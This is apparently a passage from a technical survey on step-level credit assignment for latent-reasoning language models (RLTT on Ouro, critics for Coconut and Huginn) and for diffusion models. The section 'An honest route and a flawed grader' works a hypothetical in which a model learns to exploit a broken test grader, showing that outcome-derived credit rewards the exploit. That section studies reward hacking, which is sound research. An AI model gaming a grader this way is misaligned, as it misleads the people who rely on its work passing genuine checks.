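Ouro's passes don't need added noise, because each pass already produces its own probabilities for the next word. Ordinary GRPO uses only the probabilities from the last pass. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, argue that this is why earlier attempts at reinforcement learning did little for Ouro. Their method, RLTT (Reward Latent Thought Trajectories), uses all four passes. Word $j$ of attempt $i$ contributes this to the update:

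$$\hat A_i\,\Big(\omega_1\nabla\log P^{(1)}_{i,j}+\omega_2\nabla\log P^{(2)}_{i,j}+\omega_3\nabla\log P^{(3)}_{i,j}+\omega_4\nabla\log P^{(4)}_{i,j}\Big)$$

Here $P^{(t)}_{i,j}$ is the probability that pass $t$ gives to the word, and $\hat A_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole attempt. Training averages these contributions over the words of each attempt and then over the attempts. The weights $\omega_t$ sum to 1, and setting $\omega_4=1$ and the others to zero gives the ordinary method.

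Williams and Tureci tried three sets of weights. Uniform weighting gives each of the four passes 0.25. Progressive weighting gives later passes more weight, and its simplest form uses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The main experiments weight each pass by the probability that Ouro's exit gate would stop there.

They trained on problems from MATH for 140 steps. These are the percentages for Ouro-2.6B on MATH problems, three sets of competition problems, and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

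| Ouro-2.6B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | BeyondAIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.6 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 18.7 |
| GRPO | 79.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| RLTT | 86.0 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 16.0 | 38.4 |

The AIME 2024 score doubles, but the test has only 30 problems, so the increase is from 5 correct answers to 10. When Williams and Tureci sampled answers ten times with some randomness, the averages were 32.3% and 17.7%, so the gap doesn't depend on one lucky set of answers.

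RLTT makes the training signal denser without identifying which pass helped, because the advantage $\hat A_i$ has no index for the pass. Suppose the right next word is "17" and the four passes give it probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The third pass made the biggest improvement, but if the attempt succeeds, all four get the same positive advantage. The gradient on the word's score within a pass is proportional to one minus the word's probability in that pass, so with uniform weights it is largest for the first pass (0.9) and small for the third (0.2). RLTT trains the early passes to predict the last pass's output rather than rewarding the pass that improved the prediction most.

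The model performed similarly under all three weightings, solving 11, 9 and 10 of the AIME 2024 problems and scoring between 85.0% and 86.8% on MATH-500. If the method depended on crediting the right passes, we would expect the weights to matter more.

The early passes did improve. When Ouro used only two passes per word, it scored 81.2% on MATH-500 after RLTT and 66.2% after GRPO. The RLTT-trained model also wrote shorter solutions, which matters for the results above because answers to the competition problems were limited to 3,072 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Williams and Tureci attribute the competition gains mainly to finishing within the limit, since the GRPO-trained model often ran out of space before answering. On MATH-500, RLTT's lead shrank from 36 points with a limit of 1,024 tokens to 9 points with a limit of 4,096.

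Ouro can score much higher under a looser cap. *Recurrent Self-Improvement* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.1% on AIME 2024 for the same 2.6B model before any further training, nearly twice RLTT's score under the cap. The paper also notes that RLTT's memory use grows with the number of passes, which makes training on long answers hard.

*Beyond the Last Loop* (Zhang, 2026) tested the released RLTT code on the smaller Ouro-1.4B, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. RLTT lowered the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 61.2% to 50.2%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 62.3%. Under RLTT, the entropy of the first pass (how widely it spreads probability over possible words) fell to 23% of its starting level. Zhang attributes this to the way RLTT trains early passes on words that the last pass chose.

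This result comes from one run by the inventor of a competing method, on a smaller model with different training problems. Williams and Tureci also saw entropy fall, but they interpreted it as justified confidence. RLTT still gained from repeated sampling, and the first two passes remained clearly different from the last. But their tests used short answers. Plausibly, both results occur because RLTT makes the model settle on its words earlier, which helps when answers must be short and may hurt when a problem needs long exploration.

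*LoopRPT* (2026) comes closer to evaluating single passes. It gives each pass its own reward, measured relative to a slowly updated copy of the model, and adds noise to the hidden states to create alternatives to compare. But these rewards are based on predicting a difficult next word in ordinary text, not on solving a whole problem.

### Can totals reveal the value of the parts?

Equal credit is a design choice in RLTT, and there is a theoretical case that final results contain enough information to do better. A shopper who has only the totals of many receipts can work out the price of each item if the baskets overlap in enough different ways. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) applies the same idea to attempts, fitting a function that gives every step a reward so that the step rewards in each attempt add up as closely as possible to its final reward. Any learning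 method that needs step rewards can then use this function.

They prove that the inferred rewards predict a policy's total reward well when there is enough data. (A policy is a model's rule for choosing its next step.) If $J(\pi)$ is the true expected reward of policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ is the estimate, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\ \lesssim\ H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

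where $H$ is the number of steps in an attempt, $n$ is the number of attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. Attempts four times as long need about 64 times as much data for the same bound. That is expensive, but the cost grows polynomially with length, where people had feared exponential growth. Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome supervision does worse in practice, the algorithms are probably at fault.

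The guarantee has three main conditions:

- One fixed policy produced all the attempts independently, before the learning started. Reinforcement learning on language models usually produces new attempts as the model changes.
- The true step rewards are among the candidates.
- The data cover the steps that the new policy will take. The number $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a step from a given state and how often the data contain it.

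Coverage is hard to achieve for language models. In a board game, many openings lead to the same position, so their data can be combined. In text, the state includes everything written so far, so two attempts share a state only if they match word for word up to that point. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole attempts. If a new policy doubles the probability of each word in a 20-word solution, that solution becomes about a million times as likely.

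Continuous thoughts make this worse, because two randomly drawn vectors are practically never identical. A learner would have to treat similar vectors as the same state and assume that they lead to similar results. So the theorem answers a general objection to outcome data but gives little assurance about any particular hidden reasoner.

### Why step credit leaves the best policy unchanged

Even perfectly accurate credit for each step would not change which behaviour is best. This follows from a result about reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards along the way to guide a learner.

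Shaping can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding towards a goal but received no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting the reward on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and make the bonus for each step the change in potential:

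$$F(s_{t-1},s_t)=\gamma\,\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})$$

The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and is 1 when only the final result matters. A cyclist who rides in a circle now earns no net bonus, because the losses on the way back cancel the gains on the way out.

The proof for $\gamma=1$ takes one line. Suppose every attempt ends after some number of steps $T$, and set the potential of the end state to zero. The bonuses in an attempt add up to

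$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, leaving a total reward of $R-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting state $s_0$ is the question, which the model can't change, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy look best in some environments.

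Each step's advantage is the change in value it produces, and the value at the end of an attempt is the reward. When the advantages are added up, the intermediate values cancel in the same way, leaving $R-V(s_0)$. A model that maximizes its total advantage therefore also maximizes its final reward. Jia and colleagues prove that this works for the advantages of any policy, not only the one in training.

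Using success rates themselves as step rewards has no such guarantee. Two steps that each have a 90% chance of success would receive a total reward of 1.8, and four would receive 3.6, so padding the solution would increase the reward. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which the best policy under such rewards scores below the true best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward.

Shaping can still make learning much faster. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because the reward then shows immediately whether a step was a mistake. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, shaping affects the updates in the same way as using the potentials as initial value estimates. The proof covers learners that keep value estimates, which GRPO doesn't do. A similar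 result holds for policy gradients, where exact advantages give the same average update as the final reward, with less noise.

So credit that comes purely from outcomes can speed up learning, but it adds no standard of conduct that the final reward lacked.

### An honest route and a flawed grader

Suppose a model has to write a program that an automatic grader will test, and a flaw in the grader lets some programs pass without doing the job. The model's first hidden step commits it either to trying to do the job, which passes 60% of the time, or to exploiting the flaw, which passes 95% of the time.

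Continuing from each first step and counting successes gives a value of 0.60 for the honest step and 0.95 for the cheating step. A step's advantage also depends on the value before the step, which depends on how often the model currently takes each route. If the model cheats in one attempt out of ten, the value before the step is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.635.

| Attempts that use the exploit | Value before the step | Credit for the honest step | Credit for the exploiting step |
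|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.635 | −0.035 | +0.315 |
| 50% | 0.775 | −0.175 | +0.175 |
| 90% | 0.915 | −0.315 | +0.035 |

The honest step gets negative credit in every row, and the exploit's credit is always 0.35 higher. More continuations or a better value estimate would measure this gap more accurately but not remove it. Training on the credit makes the exploit more common, which moves the model toward the lower rows of the table.

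A supervisor might try to encourage the honest route by giving its first state a potential of 1. The model would gain 1 on entering that state but lose it by the end of the attempt, when the potential returns to zero, so the honest route would still earn 0.60 on average and the exploit 0.95.

Another idea is to have a trustworthy model continue from each step. If it took over after the exploiting first step, it might abandon the exploit and succeed 50% of the time, so the first step would get a credit of 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. But if the model in training continues the exploit at its second step, the chance of success rises from 0.50 to 0.95, and that step earns +0.45. The total is again +0.35, while the honest route averages zero.

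The trusted model would make a difference if training rewarded each step only for its own credit and ignored credit earned later. The first exploiting step would then look like a plain mistake. But the standard would then depend on how the trusted model behaves, not only on the outcome.

For ordinary training to favour the honest route, the supervisor has to add a reward of more than 0.35 for that route, which the model keeps, or an equally large penalty for the exploit. Either way, a person or system has to recognise which route the model took. A reader may be able to tell from a written plan, but a success rate attached to a vector doesn't show whether the program works or the grader is broken.

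## Can a trained critic score continuous thoughts?

Measuring a hidden step's value by continuing from it many times takes a lot of computation, so researchers have trained critics to predict the value from the vectors. These critics can pick out better attempts, but the benefit varies widely. On Coconut, they have recovered only a small part of the gain that perfect selection would give. A critic for the looped model Huginn recovered most of that gain on one set of easy problems, but it scored the states behind a finished answer, which is probably easier than scoring an intermediate step.

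### Choosing among Coconut's attempts

Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, adapted the Math-Shepherd recipe for written steps to a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut. The model produces six vectors per problem, and they are normally the same every time. To vary them, the researchers used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They kept it on while the model produced the vectors and turned it off for the written answer.

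The model then finished each problem ten times from each vector. A hard label marked the vector good if any of the ten answers was right, and a soft label recorded the share that were right. The step critic, another copy of the Coconut model with a few extra layers that output scores, learned to predict both labels. An outcome critic learned to predict only whether the final answer was right.

These are the percentages of GSM8K problems solved when each method chose among the attempts. Perfect selection means choosing the right answer whenever at least one attempt has it.

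| Attempts | Majority vote | Outcome critic | Step critic, hard labels | Step critic, soft labels | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.08 | 31.08 | 31.08 | 31.08 | 31.08 |
| 4 | 31.61 | 32.15 | 32.45 | 32.37 | 38.67 |
| 16 | 32.15 | 32.37 | 33.36 | 32.37 | 42.61 |
| 32 | 32.15 | 31.39 | 32.83 | 33.28 | 44.43 |

With 16 attempts, the best critic recovered about a fifth of the possible gain:

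$$\frac{33.36-31.08}{42.61-31.08}=\frac{2.28}{11.53}\approx 20\%$$

That is about 30 of the 1,319 test problems, and 16 more than majority voting solved. It slightly overstates the critic's benefit, because it is the best result in the table. With 32 attempts, the same critic recovered 13%. The starting point of 31.08% also comes from a single attempt with dropout on, which is slightly worse than running the model normally, so part of the gain only offsets the loss from dropout.

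Majority voting did badly because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. In 32 attempts at a problem, the right answer came up 9.8 times on average and the most common wrong answer 15.9 times.

The step critic accepted too many bad vectors. On a separate test set in which 28% of the vectors were good, it marked 9,478 vectors as good, but only 42% of those were actually good. Its training data had equal numbers of good and bad vectors, which probably made it too ready to mark vectors as good. The outcome critic was better at classification, recognising 76% of correct attempts and rejecting 73% of wrong ones, but it was no better at choosing among attempts. We would expect this if it had mostly learned which problems were easy, because that doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same problem.

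### One lucky continuation in ten

The labels are probably part of the trouble. If a continuation from some vector succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ continuations succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. For a vector with a 10% chance of success and ten continuations, this is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

So this vector gets a hard label of "good" about 65% of the time, even though nine in ten continuations from it fail. Wang and colleagues used 20 continuations to label their test set, which raises the figure to 88%. The critic was therefore tested against more lenient labels than the ones it was trained on.

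| Chance of success from the vector | Labelled good with 10 continuations | Labelled good with 20 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99% |

The labeling rule does the most harm on problems the model solves only some of the time, which are also where a critic is most useful. The critic's choice of attempt makes no difference on problems the model always or never solves. It matters a great deal when the model solves a problem 30% of the time, but a typical early vector then gets a good label whether its own attempt succeeds or fails. The critic mostly learns from these labels which problems the model can sometimes solve.

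Soft labels don't have this threshold, but ten continuations are a small sample. For a vector with a 10% chance of success, the estimate has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points and is zero 35% of the time. Selecting by soft scores also worked no better overall than selecting by hard ones, so the any-success rule can't be the only problem.

### Do good and bad vectors look different?

Wang and colleagues next compared the good and bad vectors directly. Isotropy is 1 if vectors spread evenly over all their dimensions and near 0 if they use only a few. It was 0.0134 for good vectors and 0.0130 for bad ones. Sparsity, which measures how much a few large numbers dominate each vector, was also nearly the same. On a two-dimensional map, good and bad vectors were completely mixed, and the two visible clusters only separated the first vector of each pair from the second.

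This is fairly weak evidence that a critic has nothing to detect. Two groups of vectors can have the same isotropy and sparsity but lie in different places, and a critic could separate them by location. The map also combines many problems, so differences between problems may hide a difference between two attempts at the same problem.

The path through the six vectors was not much more informative. Its bending, its straightness and the similarity of neighbouring vectors did not differ significantly between right and wrong attempts. Right attempts were slightly more spread out around their centre, by 0.17 standard deviations. If spread follows a bell curve in both groups, a random right attempt will have the wider path only about 55% of the time. (The paper calls this measure compactness and suggests at one point that right paths are more concentrated, but by its own formula a higher value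 means more spread.)

Among attempts where the critic judged every step correctly, the difference in spread was 1.14 standard deviations. The paper calls this small, but it is large by the usual conventions. The difference may still reflect how the critic judges more than what makes reasoning good. A critic that relies on spread will be right on the attempts where spread happens to indicate the correct judgment, and this comparison includes only attempts the critic judged correctly.

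The team also mixed random noise into the vectors and gave the model five attempts at each problem. Without noise, at least one attempt was right on 39.2% of problems. This fell to 38.7% with 20% noise, 20.3% with 60% noise, and 12.6% with pure noise. The model could therefore solve about a third as many problems without any useful vectors as it did without noise, and a critic that scores vectors has little to work with on those problems.

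Wang and colleagues blame Coconut's training, which scores only the written text and doesn't train the model to separate good vectors from bad ones. They suggest adding a training objective that does.

### Training the critic to compare attempts

Training the critic better also helps, without any change to the model. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, You, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of GPT-2 Coconut model and also varied its vectors with dropout. They trained their critic, LatentRM, on 128 continuations per vector instead of ten. For a vector that leads to the right answer 10% of the time, this cuts the standard error of the estimate from 9.5 percentage points to 2.7. With eight attempts per problem and six vectors per attempt, it requires 6,144 continuations per problem. They left out problems where the attempts were all right or all wrong.

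They also trained the critic to compare vectors from the same step of different attempts. If the critic gives attempt $n$ a score of $r_t^{(n)}$ at step $t$, the training turns the $N$ scores into shares:

$$p_t^{(n)}=\frac{\exp\big(r_t^{(n)}\big)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp\big(r_t^{(m)}\big)}$$

Training raises the shares of vectors with higher success rates. If the critic adds 2 to every score because the problem looks easy, the shares don't change, so the critic can improve only by finding differences between attempts at the same problem.

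These are the percentages of problems solved with different versions of the critic (the paper gives the number of attempts as both 8 and 32):

| Method of choosing | GSM8K | GSM8K with larger numbers |
|---|---|---|
| LatentRM | 35.4 | 7.8 |
| LatentRM, each vector judged separately | 33.5 | 7.4 |
| LatentRM, labels from the attempt's final answer only | 30.7 | 6.0 |
| Untrained critic | 28.9 | 5.8 |
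| Majority vote | 33.6 | 6.1 |

An untrained critic in effect picks at random, so LatentRM is 6.5 points better than a random attempt. Both the comparisons and the continuations contribute to this gain. When the critic judged each vector separately, it did no better than a majority vote on GSM8K, though it still beat it on the problems with larger numbers.

The benefit over ordinary use of the model is much smaller, because Coconut scores 34.0% with dropout off. With four attempts, LatentRM reached 34.5%, and perfect selection would have reached 46.7%. LatentRM therefore recovered about 4% of the possible gain over the model's normal performance, compared with about 31% of the possible gain over a random attempt, the baseline used in the calculation for Wang and colleagues.

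You et al. also used the critic during the reasoning, dropping weak attempts after each vector and continuing the strong ones. This was no better than scoring complete attempts, and it was worse on the problems with larger numbers. They suspect that errors in the early scores made the search drop promising attempts. This is a bad sign for process supervision, which is largely meant to judge each step before later work depends on it.

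Later critics also learn by ranking. *LOCKR* (2026), for example, uses such a critic with diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps. When an answer looks doubtful, the system generates several repairs, and the critic scores each one from the hidden states produced while generating it. The system then combines that score with other evidence, including how well the answers agree.

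### A critic for Huginn's passes

Detection worked much better on the looped model Huginn, with its usual 32 passes. Each run starts from random noise, so attempts differ without dropout. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) had the model write an answer and, for each pass, averaged its state over all the words of that answer. This gave 32 vectors of 5,280 numbers each. A small network took the whole sequence as input and predicted whether the answer was right. It learned only from final answers, without continuations from intermediate passes.

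The detection score below (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns give the percentage of problems solved without the critic and with the critic used to help choose among 20 attempts.

| Task | Detection score | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 0.987 | 51.7 | 53.8 |
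| GSM8K | 0.884 | 32.6 | 38.5 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.807 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.671 | 50.0 | 51.7 |

The best method without the critic, which used the model's confidence in its answers, reached 34.2% on GSM8K.

Detection improved as the critic read more passes and then levelled off, at close to 1.0 on SVAMP and around 0.8 on MBPP. Du and colleagues found little difference between right and wrong attempts in the first passes. Their experiments with one-digit sums suggest why. For (3 × 2) + 1, the most likely digit in the model's state was 6 at pass 32 and 7 at pass 64. For (8 − 2) + 2, it was 6 at both passes. Both runs had a correct partial result at pass 32, but only the first finished the sum.

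The highest detection score did not produce the largest gain. On SVAMP, the 20 attempts were all right for 486 of 1,000 problems and all wrong for 454, so the critic's choice mattered for only 60. A critic can get a high detection score on such data mainly by recognising which problems the model can solve. But this critic also seems to have chosen well among attempts at the same problem. The overall accuracy in this test implies that it picked a right answer for about 53 of the 60, compared with about 31 for a random choice. That is roughly three quarters of the possible gain over random choice, though on a small number of easy problems.

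With fewer passes, more problems had both right and wrong attempts for the critic to choose between. With 16 passes, this was true of 136 SVAMP problems. On GSM8K, the critic raised accuracy from 33.3% to 43.4% with 16 passes, from 32.6% to 39.8% with 24, and from 32.6% to 37.8% with 32. The last figure differs slightly from the 38.5% in the main results. Du and colleagues attribute this pattern to the loss of variety as the passes continue.

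The critic also transferred between tasks. When trained on commonsense questions, it improved Huginn's mathematics, and one critic trained on all the tasks did about as well as the specialised ones. This may be because Huginn shows similar signs of trouble, such as a state that fails to settle, on different kinds of problems.

### How much to trust the highest score

Du and colleagues don't simply keep the attempt with the highest score. Their method, Latent Thinking Optimization, draws one of the 20 attempts at random and accepts it with probability

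$$\phi_i=\exp\!\left(\frac{r_i-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_i$ is its score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest score in the group. If the method rejects an attempt, it draws again. Suppose three attempts score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Their acceptance probabilities are 100%, 61% and 3%, so the method ends up choosing them 61%, 37% and 2% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it would choose the first one 99% of the time.

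The rule comes from maximising the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[r(x,z)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $z$ is an attempt at problem $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's distribution over attempts, $\pi$ is the new distribution, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. The optimal $\pi$ multiplies each attempt's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes best-of-N selection.

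The penalty protects against errors by the critic. Suppose ten right attempts score 0.95 and one wrong attempt scores 0.99. Best-of-N always chooses the wrong one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, each right attempt has a 67% chance of acceptance when drawn, and the method chooses the wrong one only 13% of the time. Larger groups are more likely to include an overrated attempt. If the critic badly overrates 1% of attempts, 18% of groups of 20 will contain at least one of them, as will 87% of groups of 200.

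However, if one right attempt scored 0.99 and ten wrong ones scored 0.95, the same rule would miss the right one 87% of the time. A larger $\beta$ therefore makes sense when small differences in score are unreliable and the original model is usually right.

Du and colleagues also prove that if no score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the success rate is within $\sqrt{4\varepsilon/\beta}$ of what a perfect critic would achieve under the same rule. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this bound is informative only if every error is below 0.025. A good detection score doesn't establish that, because it measures ranking across many attempts and gives little information about the worst error. In practice, the method beat the base model at every $\beta$ they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

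### Why Huginn's critic did better

Huginn has about 28 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model, and larger models may have more informative states. None of these experiments trained the same critic on Coconut models of different sizes, so size could well matter. Looping doesn't seem necessary, because Du and colleagues got similar results from ordinary language models by treating layers as passes. On GSM8K, their method raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 22.3% to 38.9%, while majority voting reached 27.5%. Detection was only slightly better on the 13-billion-parameter version (0.868) than on the 7-billion one (0.858).

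Coconut's training is a less convincing explanation on its own, because Huginn's training also didn't reward it for separating good states from bad ones, yet the critic could still tell Huginn's good and bad states apart.

The amount of information in the states is also unlikely to be the main limit. Six GPT-2 vectors contain 4,608 numbers and Huginn's 32 averaged vectors contain 168,960, but a critic can work with fewer. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) trained critics with about 2 million parameters on the hidden states of models that reason in ordinary text. On GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, a critic that read only the final state, which has 2,048 numbers, chose a right answer from eight attempts on 86.1% of problems. Reading the state at the end of every written step, from four layers, raised this only to 86.9%.

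A more likely explanation is timing. Coconut's step critic scores vectors before the model has written any of its answer. Huginn's critic scores an average over the whole answer, and even the early passes for the last word draw on all the words before it. When Du and colleagues averaged over only the first ten tokens, the detection score on GSM8K fell from 0.884 to 0.742. With only the last ten tokens, it was 0.863.

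Li and Zhu found a similar pattern in models that think at length in text before they answer. For Qwen3-4B on MATH problems, the critic ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one at the same problem 88% of the time when given only the states from the final answer, but 67% of the time when also given those from the thinking. They suggest that an intermediate state may reflect a mistake that the model later corrects.

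*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether a critic can predict success before the model states an answer. The critic read the hidden states of the RLTT-trained version of the looped model Ouro over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, excluding attempts that had already stated an answer. On logic puzzles, its detection score was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its words. Much of the critic's score may reflect the difficulty of the puzzles. On a second, harder set, predictions from the model's confidence and simple facts about the question, such as the number of rules, scored 0.681, and predictions from the hidden states scored 0.683.

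When Kirin compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, the hidden-state score was higher for the right attempt in 74% of 73 pairs. A simple classifier that used the model's written text did as well, at 75%. On GSM8K, the hidden-state score was higher for the right attempt in 53% of 253 pairs, which could be chance. He also tried to improve the model's answers by steering its states and by giving more passes to questions that looked hard, but neither worked.

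Hidden states contain some early evidence of failure, but so far it is much weaker than the evidence available once the answer is complete. Huginn's results therefore don't show that a critic could supervise Coconut's vectors one at a time.

### What a high score means

All these critics predict whether the reasoning will succeed, not whether a step is valid. Du and colleagues note that a hidden state may not be correct or incorrect in itself, so they call a sequence of states correct if it leads to a right answer.

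In the noise experiment, GPT-2 still solved some problems after pure noise had replaced its vectors. Monte Carlo labelling would mark those noise vectors as good, because the model succeeds when it continues from them. A critic trained on the labels would then learn to give high scores to vectors that contain no reasoning.

A critic is also tied to the model whose states it learned from. The same text critic can score any model's written solution because words mean much the same whoever wrote them, but the numbers in a hidden vector have no meaning shared across models. Two models could represent the same partial result in different directions of their vector spaces, and the vectors of GPT-2 and Huginn have different numbers of dimensions. Wang and colleagues therefore had to build their critics from the Coconut model itself. The transfer that Du and colleagues found was between tasks on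 the same model.

Closely related models are a partial exception. Kirin trained classifiers to rank finished answers from the states of the RLTT-trained Ouro, then used them unchanged on two earlier versions of the model. They came within three percentage points of the accuracy of classifiers trained on those versions, so a critic may still work after some further training of its model. But in a small test, classifiers of this kind did no better than chance at predicting which of the model's own answers were right.

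## How can single denoising steps be supervised in diffusion models?

Denoising steps are easier to supervise than continuous thoughts because the model's output at any step yields a guess at the finished image that a person or an automatic scorer can assess. Researchers have scored these guesses, trained critics on the noisy states themselves, and divided the finished image's score among the steps. In at least some tests, each of these approaches has worked better than giving every step equal credit, and much of the benefit is faster training.

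### From noise to image

Most text-to-image models work on a latent, a compressed version of a picture that a separate network, the autoencoder, converts to and from pixels. Generation starts with a latent of random noise. At each step, the model takes in the current latent, the prompt and the noise level, and removes a little of the noise. The user can change the number of steps, and the experiments below use between 10 and 50.

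Flow-matching models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, follow an especially simple version of this process. Training mixes a clean latent $x_0$ with random noise $x_1$:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

The mixture is all noise at $t=1$ and the clean latent at $t=0$. The network learns to predict the velocity $v=x_1-x_0$, which points from the clean latent towards the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts at $t=1$ and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction opposite to the predicted velocity.

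Large shapes emerge before fine details. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, explain this with the ratio of signal to noise for a pattern of spatial frequency $k$ (higher for finer patterns):

$$k^{-\alpha}\cdot\frac{(1-t)^2}{t^2}$$

The first factor, with $\alpha$ above zero, reflects that natural images have most of their energy in broad patterns, while noise is equally strong at every scale. The second factor rises from 1/81 at $t=0.9$ to 1 at $t=0.5$ and 81 at $t=0.1$. All patterns become clearer at the same rate, but the broad ones start out much clearer, so early steps settle the layout and late steps add texture.

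### One score for the whole image

In 2023 Kevin Black and colleagues introduced DDPO, which treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt, the noise level and the current latent, and the action is the choice of the next latent. The model receives a reward only when the image is finished. Training uses the same kind of policy-gradient update as text generation, with one term for each latent instead of each word. Liao, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoCA* that this update multiplies every term by the same score, that of the finished image, although some steps affect the image much more than others.

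This update needs a probability for each step. Older diffusion samplers provide one because they draw the next latent at random, but a flow model's steps are normally deterministic, like Coconut's vectors. Flow-GRPO (2025), which brought GRPO to flow models, makes each step random by adding noise, and corrects the direction of movement so that the latents at each noise level keep the same overall distribution. It still gives every step of an attempt the same advantage.

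Savani and colleagues show two attempts at one prompt that both end with a score of about 0.90. One attempt gets worse at $t=0.86$ and then recovers, and the other drops sharply at $t=0.71$. Flow-GRPO would reinforce the steps that made an attempt worse as strongly as the steps that improved it.

### Why ordinary scorers misjudge noisy images

One way to supervise single denoising steps is to score the image after each step. The usual scorers, such as PickScore and ImageReward, are networks trained on people's choices between finished images. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why these scorers work badly partway through generation. First, they need pixels, so the system has to predict a clean latent and decode it before scoring. Second, at high noise the predicted image is very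 blurred and unlike the scorer's training data. Third, most scorers don't take the noise level as an input, so they can't tell blur that is normal at an early step from blur that would be a fault at the end.

An earlier method, SPO, adapted an image scorer to different denoising steps, but its scores were so inaccurate at high noise that training skipped the noisiest fifth of the steps. Those steps determine the image's layout, so a supervisor would most want to judge them.

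### Scoring a predicted clean image

A flow model's prediction of the clean image takes one line to derive. Subtract $t$ times the velocity from the current latent:

$$x_t-t\,v=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1-t(x_1-x_0)=x_0$$

Suppose one number in the clean latent is 2, the noise there is −1, and $t=0.8$. The mixture is −0.4 and the velocity is −3, so −0.4 + 0.8 × 3 recovers the clean value, 2. The network already estimates $v$ to take the step, so predicting the clean latent takes almost no extra computation.

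The recovery is exact only if the network predicts the true velocity. At high noise, many images could have produced the same latent, and the network predicts the average velocity over all of them. If half of those images have a 2 in this position and half have a 0, the recovered value is 1, which none of them has. This averaging blurs early predictions.

At every stage of generation, Savani and colleagues' method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, finishes the image in five quick deterministic steps to get a sharper picture to score. It credits each generation step with the change in score, called its gain. All attempts at a prompt start from the same noise, and the method compares gains across all attempts and steps together. Comparing them separately at each step slowed learning, probably because it exaggerated the small gains of the late steps.

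On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with ten steps per image, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO learned faster than Flow-GRPO in all four main settings and finished with a higher reward in three. Its extra predictions made each round of generation take about 1.8 to 3.8 times as long, but training still converged 20–40% sooner overall.

The improvement in the finished model was smaller. GenEval checks whether a picture has the right objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions. After training on PickScore, and with the usual guidance towards the prompt, the model scored 0.71 on GenEval with stepwise credit and 0.68 with Flow-GRPO, up from 0.63 before training. Without that guidance, both methods reached 0.60.

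The researchers report that after 400 GPU hours of training on GenEval itself, stepwise credit reached 0.87 and Flow-GRPO reached 0.72. Flow-GRPO can score higher than that. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) credits it with raising GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95%. The 400-hour comparison is therefore evidence that stepwise credit speeds up learning, not that it leads to a higher final score.

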